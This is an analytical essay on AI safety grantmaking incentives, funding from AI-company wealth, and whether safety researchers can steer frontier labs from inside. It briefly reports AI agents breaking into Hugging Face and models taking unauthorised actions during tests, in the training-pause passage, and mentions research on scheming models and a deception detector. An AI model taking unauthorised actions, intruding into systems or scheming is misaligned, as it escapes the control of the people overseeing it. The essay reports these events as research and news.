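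Coefficient had also supplied well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety through 2024, according to a January 2025 estimate cited by 80,000 Hours. The estimate leaves out private grants, which 80,000 Hours believes are a small share. Coefficient's money no longer comes from just one couple. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, about a fifth of its giving across all causes. But the couple can still cut off funding for whole topics, as their foundation, Good Ventures, once did for some of the areas Coefficient worked on.

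Hazell, who worked for two and a half years as a grantmaker on Coefficient's AI governance team, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and called it low-confidence. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles raises it to perhaps 70 to 90.

| Money | People | Money per person |
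|---|---|---|
| $400 million (Coefficient, 2025) | 30–60 | $7–13 million |
| $1 billion (Coefficient's plan for 2026) | 30–60 | $17–33 million |
| $1 billion (Coefficient's plan for 2026) | 70–90 | $11–14 million |

These averages are too low because they divide Coefficient's spending alone by the number of people working at all funders. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, has told potential recruits that a new AI grantmaker there would likely move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. That was a recruitment pitch, but it isn't far from the top of the range. 80,000 Hours expects a junior grantmaker at other funders to move less than $30 million.

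Large sums per grantmaker don't prove that anyone is careless. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation it had helped to start. That grant is larger than any of the yearly averages in the table, and a grantmaker could spend months on it. Someone who makes fifty small grants to strangers may give out far less money yet check each applicant much less thoroughly.

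Hours per application would be a better measure, but none of these sources reports them. They can be roughly illustrated with an example. 80,000 Hours says one call for proposals might bring in 500 projects. Suppose five grantmakers have eight weeks to judge them. If they each work 40 hours a week and spend a third of their time on other duties, as Hazell did, they have about 1,070 hours in total, or just over two hours per application. If they reject 400 applications after half an hour each, they can spend nearly nine hours on each of the remaining 100. In half an hour, a grantmaker could easily miss an inflated claim that a few phone calls would expose, but a longer review would be more likely to catch it.

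### What busy grantmakers do

Applicants risk less by exaggerating when funders check fewer applications. If a staff shortage forced the fund in the earlier example to investigate one application in twenty instead of one in ten, the penalty needed to deter the same exaggeration would double to $400,000.

A fund that has no time to check a claim may reject it rather than approve it, and Hazell's experience suggests that Coefficient often did. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. Another grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looked for whatever information would let him say no fastest. A funder that rejects what it can't check will lose good projects, but it won't pay for many inflated claims. An applicant may still exaggerate to get past the first reading, but then has to pass a closer one.

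Coefficient also paused its open call for AI governance proposals in early 2026, partly to free staff to seek out projects themselves, according to Hazell. In 2025, Open Philanthropy described the call as inviting work on technical standards, detailed policy proposals and the practices of AI companies. Almost all the benefits of such work are indirect. The pause closed one route to funding for strangers who made persuasive but inflated policy claims, but it also closed that route for honest strangers, and it affected people who already knew a grantmaker less.

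Busy grantmakers also rely on other people's opinions. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders told an advocacy group in Washington that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. Hazell says grantmakers at different funders advise each other on grants. With so few grantmakers, someone caught exaggerating could lose the trust of the people who control most of the field's money, which is a stronger deterrent than a single fund's disapproval. But if one respected person overrates a project, others may repeat the opinion until it looks like independent confirmation.

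Adding more funders would make both good and weak projects more likely to get money. Suppose each funder approves a good project 50% of the time and a weak but well-presented one 10% of the time. With five funders deciding independently, the good project's chance of getting money from at least one of them rises to 97%, and the weak project's rises to 41%. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers that a proposal nobody else has funded may have been turned down for good reasons. Funders who share their assessments avoid some of these mistakes, but their decisions are then no longer independent, so a good project gets fewer real chances.

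Applicants may also start writing what the few grantmakers already believe. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that applicants might flatter them, or go to great lengths to adopt a suggestion the grantmaker didn't feel strongly about. Hazell lists feedback on an applicant's theory of change among the ways to improve a proposal. Such feedback can fix a weak plan, but it can also lead grantmakers to find a claim convincing because they suggested it themselves.

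Applicants can guess what a funder wants to hear even more easily when the call sets the subject. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. The call listed the projects the foundation wanted, and the foundation expected the first application to take under an hour. As with the list of goals that Elizabeth proposed, applicants to such a call don't have to argue that the subject matters. But they could copy their theory of change from the call, so a reader would learn little from seeing that theory in an application.

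### The dispute over scoring rubrics

In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued publicly that AI safety funders choose grants by intuition. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures had all declined to fund the group, which then shut down. The director said that none of them had explained what would have counted as success, such as how many bills the group should have helped edit for $2 million.

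The director had spent five years refereeing grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew the rubric in advance. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The director wanted AI safety funders to publish similar rubrics, but would let a grantmaker overrule the score after explaining why in writing.

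To find out why the funders worked differently, the director looked up the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety grantmaking staff at all five. Nobody appeared to have made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. One person had spent a decade as a chief development officer, which is mainly a fundraising job. Three had a few years' experience at mainstream non-profits, and two had worked briefly at mainstream charities in unrelated roles. This is decent evidence that the teams had little conventional experience, though profiles can be incomplete. It doesn't show that conventional grantmakers would have chosen better AI projects.

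The funders had some criteria. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for its governance grants, including the theory of change, the applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, and said it weighed them holistically. The LTFF's managers gave each application a numerical score. Longview says its recommendations to donors include quantitative predictions. As far as the director could find, none of them gave a fixed number of points for meeting each criterion.

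The funders saw a draft a week before publication. Several people sent corrections, but none changed the director's main point. One LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, but the homelessness competitions are counterexamples. The manager also said that the LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles. Another LTFF manager had once liked the idea of estimating how much each project reduced the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right.

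A third grantmaker made the better objection that if a funder scored advocacy groups by how many meetings they held with congressional staff, a group could book hundreds of pointless ones. The director replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that nobody abolishes restaurant inspections just because owners know what is on the checklist. But advocates are more like the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, because the most important part of their work is also the hardest to measure, whereas an inspector can see whether a floor is clean.

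A rubric would reduce inflation only if the points went to things that somebody checks. Suppose a fund gives up to 50 points for past work and up to 50 for the expected effect on the law, and takes applicants' word for the expected effect. Someone who deserves 30 points for that effect but makes a claim worth 40 gains ten points, and can see from the published rubric what to exaggerate. If the fund's own staff estimate the effect, the same exaggeration gains nothing. In either case, a rubric would also show applicants what the fund wanted, and outsiders could criticise the weights.

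The Center for AI Policy's case is weak evidence that persuasion helps win funding. Open Philanthropy told the group that its counterfactual impact fell short of an especially high bar for lobbying organisations, and that it had doubts about the group's political aptitude. The funder had considered a claim of indirect impact and discounted it, whether or not that judgment was fair. The director also had an obvious reason to find fault with the process, since the group's application had been rejected.

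### When the funder designs the project

Hazell had expected to be wary of people trying to fool a grantmaker, but found this "far less of an issue". The vast majority of people Hazell dealt with were relatively honest and well-intentioned, though some were grifters. This is the best testimony available from inside the largest funder, and it counts against the idea that lying is common. It is weaker evidence about sincere overestimation, because people who believe their own inflated claims come across as honest. Hazell was also writing to encourage people to become grantmakers, although the remark appears in a frank list of the job's drawbacks.

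Grantmakers sometimes decide what the field needs and look for people to do it, which is called active grantmaking. Jake Mendel, who works on technical safety at Coefficient Giving, mostly tries to get better proposals, for instance by pitching research topics to promising researchers. Hazell noticed that fellowships had a good record and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start one. The institute had already considered it, and Hazell's advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* takes the same approach more broadly, calling for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives.

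If a funder already believes in a project, the people it recruits have less need to claim a large impact. They mainly have to show that they can do the work, which is easier to check.

However, a grantmaker who thought of the project, found the founder and wrote the recommendation has a reason to oversell it, like the LTFF when it reported to its donors. Hazell says that a big part of the job is advocating for good grants to senior people who lack the time to investigate them, and outsiders rarely see the recommendation. 80,000 Hours advises grantmakers who are persuading donors to make a clear case "without exaggerating its potential", which suggests that some are tempted to exaggerate. Paying the second half of a grant only if the project reaches agreed milestones, which Hazell lists among a grantmaker's options, is a safeguard that works whoever wrote the plan.

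Excellent projects may be scarce even when grantmakers are too. In an older comment, Favaloro, who was then building a technical safety team at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its funding. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. If this is still true, someone with an excellent project has little reason to exaggerate once a grantmaker has looked at it properly. People with middling projects are more tempted, because they can see that funders have more money than they can easily spend.

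### Money from AI companies

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The newsletter's publisher had organised a statement criticising the company the day before. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to 80,000 Hours, hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI are concerned about AI safety.

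Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets would be created if both companies went public. If donors spent 10% of that a year, as Berger told Smith, the total would be around $40 billion, or four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. 80,000 Hours gives Ransohoff's range as $37 billion to $100 billion a year. These projections cover every cause and assume that OpenAI goes public too.

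If even 5% of $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient plans to spend on it in 2026 and more than the existing staff could handle. At $17–33 million per grantmaker, the field would need another 60 to 120 grantmakers, about twice as many as it has now. Without them, donors could leave the money unspent, make fewer but larger grants, or vet grants less thoroughly.

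Lightcone Commons lets new donors give without hiring their own staff. They can defer to evaluators on the platform, split the cost of a project with other funders, and leave whenever they like. This makes it easier to add donors than evaluators. If most new donors defer to the same few evaluators, those evaluators will influence more money, but applicants will still be writing for a small audience.

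The newest donors also have greater conflicts of interest than a donor whose fortune came from Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation's advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* is for a founding grantmaker whose programme will fund independent testing of AI models. The foundation has a stake in OpenAI, so a group that found a serious danger in the company's models could reduce the value of its own funder's assets. Employees who donate Anthropic shares face a similar conflict over work that criticises Anthropic. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives, though Berger told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake in the companies' rivalry.

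Such donors might also be too easily convinced by certain indirect claims. People who joined an AI company to make it safer, and became rich there, have a personal reason to believe that influence from inside works. They may therefore favour theories of change in which a company adopts the applicant's method over ones in which a government restrains the company. But they also know much more than outsiders about what their company would adopt, so they may be right. One could test for bias by asking donors from AI companies and other donors to rate the same anonymised proposals.

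In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. OpenAI, for example, brought in Redwood to analyse how OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Berger says such expertise wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Redwood's $36 million came from Coefficient, most of whose money was made at Facebook, so its funding so far hasn't come mainly from the companies it examines, but Stan is mostly writing about the next wave of donations.

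In October 2026 Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, drew up a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy. He later published it, with comments from about five people, as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). His first question was how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could hit old and new donors together. Another commenter wondered whether this would matter much, since safety funding might be worth far less if AI had stalled.

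Scrutiny may weaken during a funding boom, before any crash. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, had a sense, not based on data, that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022". In regranting, a donor lets other people choose where the money goes. The Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, did this in 2022, before FTX collapsed in a fraud. Young was asking about the mistakes grantmakers made, not the fraud.

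A crash in AI share prices would put a different pressure on applicants. A donor with 80% of their wealth in AI shares would be left with 36% of that wealth if the shares lost 80% of their value. Organisations that had hired during the boom would then compete for about a third of the money, with jobs depending on the next application. If funding pressure leads applicants to exaggerate, these organisations should make larger claims after the crash than before it, even though their work hadn't changed.

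## Working inside frontier AI companies: the influence argument and the record

Some of the people whose AI shares may soon fund safety grants took their jobs because of the argument that a safety-minded person should join an AI company to change what it does. This argument, called influence from inside, is also a claim of indirect impact. Unlike a grant applicant, who has to persuade a funder, someone considering a job at a frontier company (one that builds the most advanced models) may mainly need to persuade themselves and their friends, because the company will pay them well whether or not the argument is true.

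### Three claims in one argument

People who make this argument may be claiming that they will do better safety research, steer the company's decisions, or be able to warn the world when it matters. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The research claim depends on access to models, computing power and the people who build the systems. Evidence for it would be useful results that outsiders couldn't have produced. For example, Lindsey's team could edit the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic keeps private. Such work can be valuable even if the company doesn't change its plans, but somebody has to use the results.

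Testing the steering claim requires a particular decision and some evidence of what the company would have done otherwise, which is hard to get. Suppose hiring one more safety-minded person raises the chance that a company makes the safer choice from 50% to 55%. Detecting that difference reliably would require around 1,600 comparable decisions with such a hire and another 1,600 without. The public record can therefore reveal large effects, mostly of groups, but one person's modest influence could be real and not show up in it.

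For the warning claim to hold, an employee must learn something outsiders don't know, speak up or quit, and get a response. Even an employee who has never changed a decision could do this. But the claim conflicts with the other two, because anyone who resigns in protest gives up both their access and their place in the meeting. Someone who keeps quiet to protect their influence may never find the right moment to use that influence.

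### The case for joining

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) gives the most detailed career advice on this question. The 80,000 Hours staff drew on three surveys of people they regard as experts. They think technical safety research, some governance work, and information security are probably among the most useful jobs anywhere for people suited to them. Such work can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

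They are much more cautious about joining to influence a company's culture or decisions, which they say "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it can be a bonus. They advise employees who want changes to spend almost all their time doing their own jobs well, because criticism is more persuasive from a high performer. So even an adviser that recommends some of these jobs gives little support for taking one mainly to change the company's decisions.

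80,000 Hours is also connected to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' main funder, Coefficient, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The review draws on an article by Karnofsky about what AI companies can do to reduce risk, and 80,000 Hours discloses the connection in a note to the review.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith made a more personal case. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about AI systems that might seek power, and was leaving to help Anthropic design the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He expected to learn how AI development works in practice and to work closely with people likely to put alignment methods to use. He acknowledged that if the main danger comes from models that disobey the document, improving its instructions may not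 help much. He gave this objection some weight, but thought the document could matter in ways he couldn't yet foresee and that his background suited the work.

Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. It could, for example, publish demonstrations of alarming behaviour or support the right regulation. But in a footnote he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would seriously hurt its business. Those include many of the cases in which steering would matter most, because a company needs little persuasion to do what is also profitable.

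He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that nobody would be allowed to try in a wiser world. But he didn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own yet, because some competitors seemed determined to continue whatever anyone else did. He thought a time might come when it should, and wished he were more confident that it would shut down then.

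### The case against

A critic on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, said the post read like a full justification for not joining. The critic accused Carlsmith of using convoluted reasoning about a decision he knew was wrong. Another commenter replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. At one count, readers disagreed with the critic by 16 votes to 3, and with Carlsmith by 6 to 3. The critic made a stronger point in asking about alternatives, suggesting that Carlsmith could have a large impact as a lobbyist or diplomat working towards an international treaty. Carlsmith admitted he was unsure whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but chose not to explain his thinking.

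Other critics doubt that safety staff can challenge a company's basic strategy. In *evhub's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, asked what the company should do differently. He wrote that one of his team's core responsibilities was to identify where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake. A commenter praised the team's research but did not expect it to challenge the company's core beliefs. For instance, the team had shown that standard training might fail to fix a scheming model, but Anthropic was already investing in other methods, so the result gave it little reason to change its strategy. Another commenter worried that Anthropic was hiring so much of the field's talent that it could harm the field, even if every employee acted in good faith. Carlsmith accepted that this was a real downside of his own move.

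The most basic objection is that employees help the company build dangerous systems faster. 80,000 Hours thinks this is true of the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, and tells readers to avoid those jobs unless they feel very good about the company's leadership. Even safety research can have this effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

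Some people reply that someone else would have done the job anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this weak, because a company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate. The reply also undermines the case for joining, because employees who dismiss their harm on these grounds must also dismiss their good work, unless they can explain why safety staff are harder to replace.

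Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, addressed employees on 8 October 2026 in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflicted with the main goal of shipping the next model. He also admitted that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved.

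Bengio's confession is evidence that an able and well-informed person can make this mistake, but not that any particular employee is making it now. He granted that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also stood to gain from persuading employees to leave. He wrote that LawZero, the non-profit he founded, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design, lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

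### What leavers and stayers said in 2026

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many safety researchers at AI companies want to do what is right but feel that their companies are trapped in a race. They feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton didn't accuse them of bad faith. Hubinger had been Benton's manager, and Benton vouched for his sincerity, noting that he had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich.

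Benton's reason for leaving is also a claim of indirect impact. He hopes that showing independent checks are possible will shift companies' incentives and lead them to address the risks. This depends on several uncertain steps, and it deserves the same scrutiny as a claim about influence from inside a company.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, so he was not a safety researcher who had tried and failed to influence them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

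Coxon gave several accounts of why colleagues stayed. In a *Time* interview quoted by Bengio, he described an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports from an interview with *WIRED* that colleagues had also called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Someone who believes that could conclude that this is either the worst time to leave or the last chance to warn people.

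Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that pressure would make it cut corners later. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. His testimony therefore helps show how colleagues reason, but it is weak evidence that anyone had tried to steer Anthropic and failed.

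Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) still believes that the company attracts altruistic people. But if they think Anthropic is the best hope for the world, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind. The letter describes a company that was at first unsure whether to work on AI capabilities, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing forward as desirable. Carlsmith had noticed part of the same shift when he joined. He wrote that Anthropic had once taken costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggested that its reluctance was genuine, but that it had since given up that reluctance.

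Hubinger replied publicly to Coxon that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were the most worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

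The people who left and those who stayed largely agree about the danger but disagree about what would happen if careful people stopped doing this work. An employee's view of the risk, however sincere, doesn't settle that question.

### Decisions that insiders changed, or didn't

A few decisions on the public record are specific enough to examine. One comes from Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* describes a letter in which Sharma listed developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and putting them into production among his achievements. Another is Anthropic's removal of a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports the change, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher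 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* dates it to February 2026. A third, from OpenAI, appears in 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page that encourages insiders to use their leverage.

| Decision | Date | What insiders did | Evidence that they caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI | 2021 | Seven staff left OpenAI to found it | Strong. 80,000 Hours links the split to differing views on safety |
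| OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt safety policies like Anthropic's | Within about a year of summer 2023 | Anthropic's staff wrote theirs first | Moderate. The order fits, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic influenced them |
| OpenAI takes back Sam Altman as chief executive after its board fires him | Autumn 2023 | Employees threatened to leave | Strong. Altman returned after the threat, and the board was replaced |
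| OpenAI reportedly withholds computing power promised to a safety team | By spring 2024 | Senior members resigned | They failed to change it, and OpenAI then dissolved the team |
| OpenAI stops using financial pressure to silence departing staff | May 2024 | Someone made the secret terms public | Good for the public outcry, less clear for insiders |
| Anthropic deploys defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism | By February 2026 | Sharma worked on them | Sharma's own account |
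| Anthropic drops its pledge to halt development | February 2026 | Not publicly known | None in either direction |
| OpenAI makes commitments about its political activities | By 2026 | Employees raised concerns | 80,000 Hours' brief account, which doesn't name the commitments |
| OpenAI and Anthropic take steps to pause training | By September 2026 | Over 1,300 staff at several companies signed a letter | Weak. Nolan gives staff concern as part of the reason, but serious incidents also explain it |

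Employees showed their power most clearly during the crisis over Altman's firing, when their threat to leave OpenAI helped bring him back. The threat worked because it came from so many people that the company could hardly have continued without them. But they used it to overrule a board whose job was to hold the company to its mission, and their own jobs were at risk if the company fell apart. A few safety researchers have much less leverage. When several senior people left the safety team that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power, they drew attention to the broken promise, but OpenAI still disbanded the team.

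Leaving can have large effects that are hard to judge. The seven people who left OpenAI in 2021 founded Anthropic, which may have raised the industry's safety standards and also joined its race. Carlsmith felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about the actual one, though he warned that one must also imagine what its staff would otherwise be doing. Zarkesh no longer feels confident that the world is better off with Anthropic in it.

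The safety policies show that real influence may not last. Anthropic's 2023 policy probably encouraged two rivals to write their own, as supporters of influence from inside would hope. Less than three years later, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to halt. Safety staff may have fought the change and lost, or supported it because they thought a company that stopped alone would only help its competitors. Carlsmith had warned in 2025 that companies could revise such voluntary policies as competition grew. Anyone who claimed credit in 2023 for a binding commitment, knowing that the company could amend it, would have been overstating their achievement.

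The pause in training is the most recent test of the influence argument. In July 2026, staff at the leading companies signed a statement calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A copy of the signatures saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Both companies later took steps to pause training while they investigated how their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. They had strong reasons to investigate anyway, and OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. The statement may have made the pauses easier to agree on, but we can't tell whether they would have happened without it.

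Some former insiders have gained influence elsewhere. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. The experience and credibility they gained inside probably helped, but they used them after leaving, so neither case is an example of steering a company from within.

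The record is also incomplete, and the missing evidence could favour either side. When an employee quietly talks a manager out of a reckless release, outsiders see nothing happen, and confidentiality may forbid the employee to mention it. The same rules apply to employees who tried and failed. Outsiders mostly see public fights, which tend to happen after quiet persuasion has failed.

### Why outsiders can't tell conviction from convenience

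Suppose 100 people who worry about AI take well-paid jobs at a frontier company. Fifty of them thought carefully and concluded that they could reduce risk there. The other 50 wanted the salary, shares or prestige, and then found the same argument persuasive. All 100 will sincerely give the same explanation, so asking about their motives won't separate the two groups. Neither will the fact that they took the job, because both groups had a reason to take it.

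An employee's decision to stay is no more informative. 80,000 Hours notes that pay often rewards people for staying, at least in the first few years, and that some employees don't leave as soon as they think they should. Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic. This could be because the work is going well, but also because leaving is very expensive. Even employees who plan to give their money away have a financial reason to want the company to do well. According to a commenter on Hubinger's post, Anthropic matched donations three to one for staff who joined before about the middle of 2024, so an employee who planned to give away $1 million could direct $4 million to charity.

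Choices in which conviction and self-interest conflict could be more informative. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. That is good evidence of sincerity, though he still owned OpenAI shares, and a sincere forecast can be wrong. An employee could also refuse equity. A LessWrong commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* wanted Carlsmith in particular to do so, because he might one day need to be visibly free of conflicts of interest. According to another reply, a warning can be more credible from someone who stands to lose money by giving it. Hubinger's and Marks's statements have some of that credibility. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but outsiders can't easily check this.

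Former employees who speak publicly are also a skewed sample. Suppose a company has 1,000 safety-minded staff, 200 of whom have lost confidence in it. If 20% of those 200 and 2% of the other 800 leave in a year, 40 disillusioned people and 16 others will have left. If half of the disillusioned leavers and one of the others publish essays about the company, 20 of the 21 essays will be critical, although only a fifth of the staff had lost confidence. Current staff are skewed in the opposite direction. 80,000 Hours tells applicants that most employees will be honest about the good their company does, but warns that companies select people who believe in their decisions.

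Leavers also have reasons to justify their choice. Zarkesh's doubts grew over three months of conversations outside the company. Distance may have made things clearer, or the people in those conversations may have changed Zarkesh's mind, just as colleagues can change a new employee's mind. Warnings also get uneven publicity. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, yet Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. An anonymous survey of everyone at a company, including recent leavers, would be much better evidence than either group's essays. The July statement was a small step towards one, since 267 of the 1,134 people on the saved list signed anonymously, but it counted only people who agreed with it.

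### A version of the claim that could fail

Critics have asked Anthropic's staff to say in advance what evidence would make them leave. Carlsmith came closer to doing this than most people do when he wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted. He had also agreed in advance which of his writing Anthropic could review. He wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, but he didn't say under what conditions, and a reader asked about them in the comments.

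Suppose one of the two researchers who built the detector of deceptive models is considering joining a frontier company. If they predict "I'll make the company take deception more seriously", almost no outcome would prove them wrong. A more useful prediction would name a decision and a date. For example, by the end of 2027, a written rule will be in force that requires the company to run the detector before every major release and delay any model that fails. The researcher might put the chance of this at 50% if they join and 20% if they don't.

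They could make the other two claims testable in the same way. For access, they might promise to finish, within a year, one study that an outside expert agrees nobody could have done on publicly available models. For warning, they could commit to telling the board if the company releases a model that failed the test without disclosing the failure, and to resigning within a month if nothing changes. That commitment is believable only if they have enough savings to quit and haven't signed away the right to explain why.

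The researcher should also write down what would make them leave even without a scandal. They might decide to leave if the rule isn't in force by the deadline, or if the company moves them to product work for more than three months. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reduction jobs try other roles instead. A deadline matters because a company can change its strategy in small steps, none of which seems bad enough to resign over. The researcher could still stay after the deadline passes, but would have to openly give a new reason.

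A single result would prove little, since the company might adopt the rule because of a new law, or reject it despite excellent advocacy. But across 20 such hires at different companies, the estimates imply about ten successes, compared with four if none of the hires had any influence. If only four succeeded, the researchers as a group had probably overstated their influence. The 20% figure would have to come from someone with no stake in the answer, because a new employee can make their influence look larger by underestimating the chance that the company would adopt the rule without them.

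Confidentiality is an obstacle, because employees may be unable to discuss the most important decisions in public. The researcher could write the prediction before joining, when they have no secrets to protect, and give it to a friend whose income doesn't depend on the company. On the agreed date, the friend could ask whether the rule exists and whether the researcher still works there, without needing any confidential details.

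## What hiring and promotion reward

A researcher needs a job offer before they can influence a frontier company from inside. An employer can learn more about a candidate than most funds learn about an applicant. It can read their papers, run their code, call their referees, set them a task and check whether their skills suit a team with a vacancy, but it can't observe how much they will reduce the risk from AI. If employers hire mostly on what they can observe, exaggerating one's future impact should help less in getting a job than in getting a grant.

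### What employers ask for

METR, the evaluation organisation that Benton joined, judges candidates "primarily through work tests", according to its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Its *Careers* page lists a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and a trial that typically lasts about two days. Candidates can't make up for faulty code in a coding test with a moving account of how evaluations will change the law.

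Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job pays $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic wants substantial engineering experience, some empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety work. Candidates should also "care about the impacts of AI", but the listing doesn't require a theory of change. They name the teams that interest them, and if none is hiring, their application goes no further for now. OpenAI offers similar pay for its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* job, seeks "strong executors with excellent judgment" and welcomes people who have never worked on safety. Redwood Research's *Careers* page asks for a deep interest in AI safety, good communication and, for technical jobs, experience in machine learning and software.

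The companies' fellowships use similar criteria. Anthropic cares "much more" about a fellow's ability to carry out research than about credentials. Its mentors pitch the projects, so someone else has already decided why the work matters. At launch, Anthropic aimed for every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. OpenAI (2026) requires references for its fellowship and expects a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, which a mentor can inspect within months.

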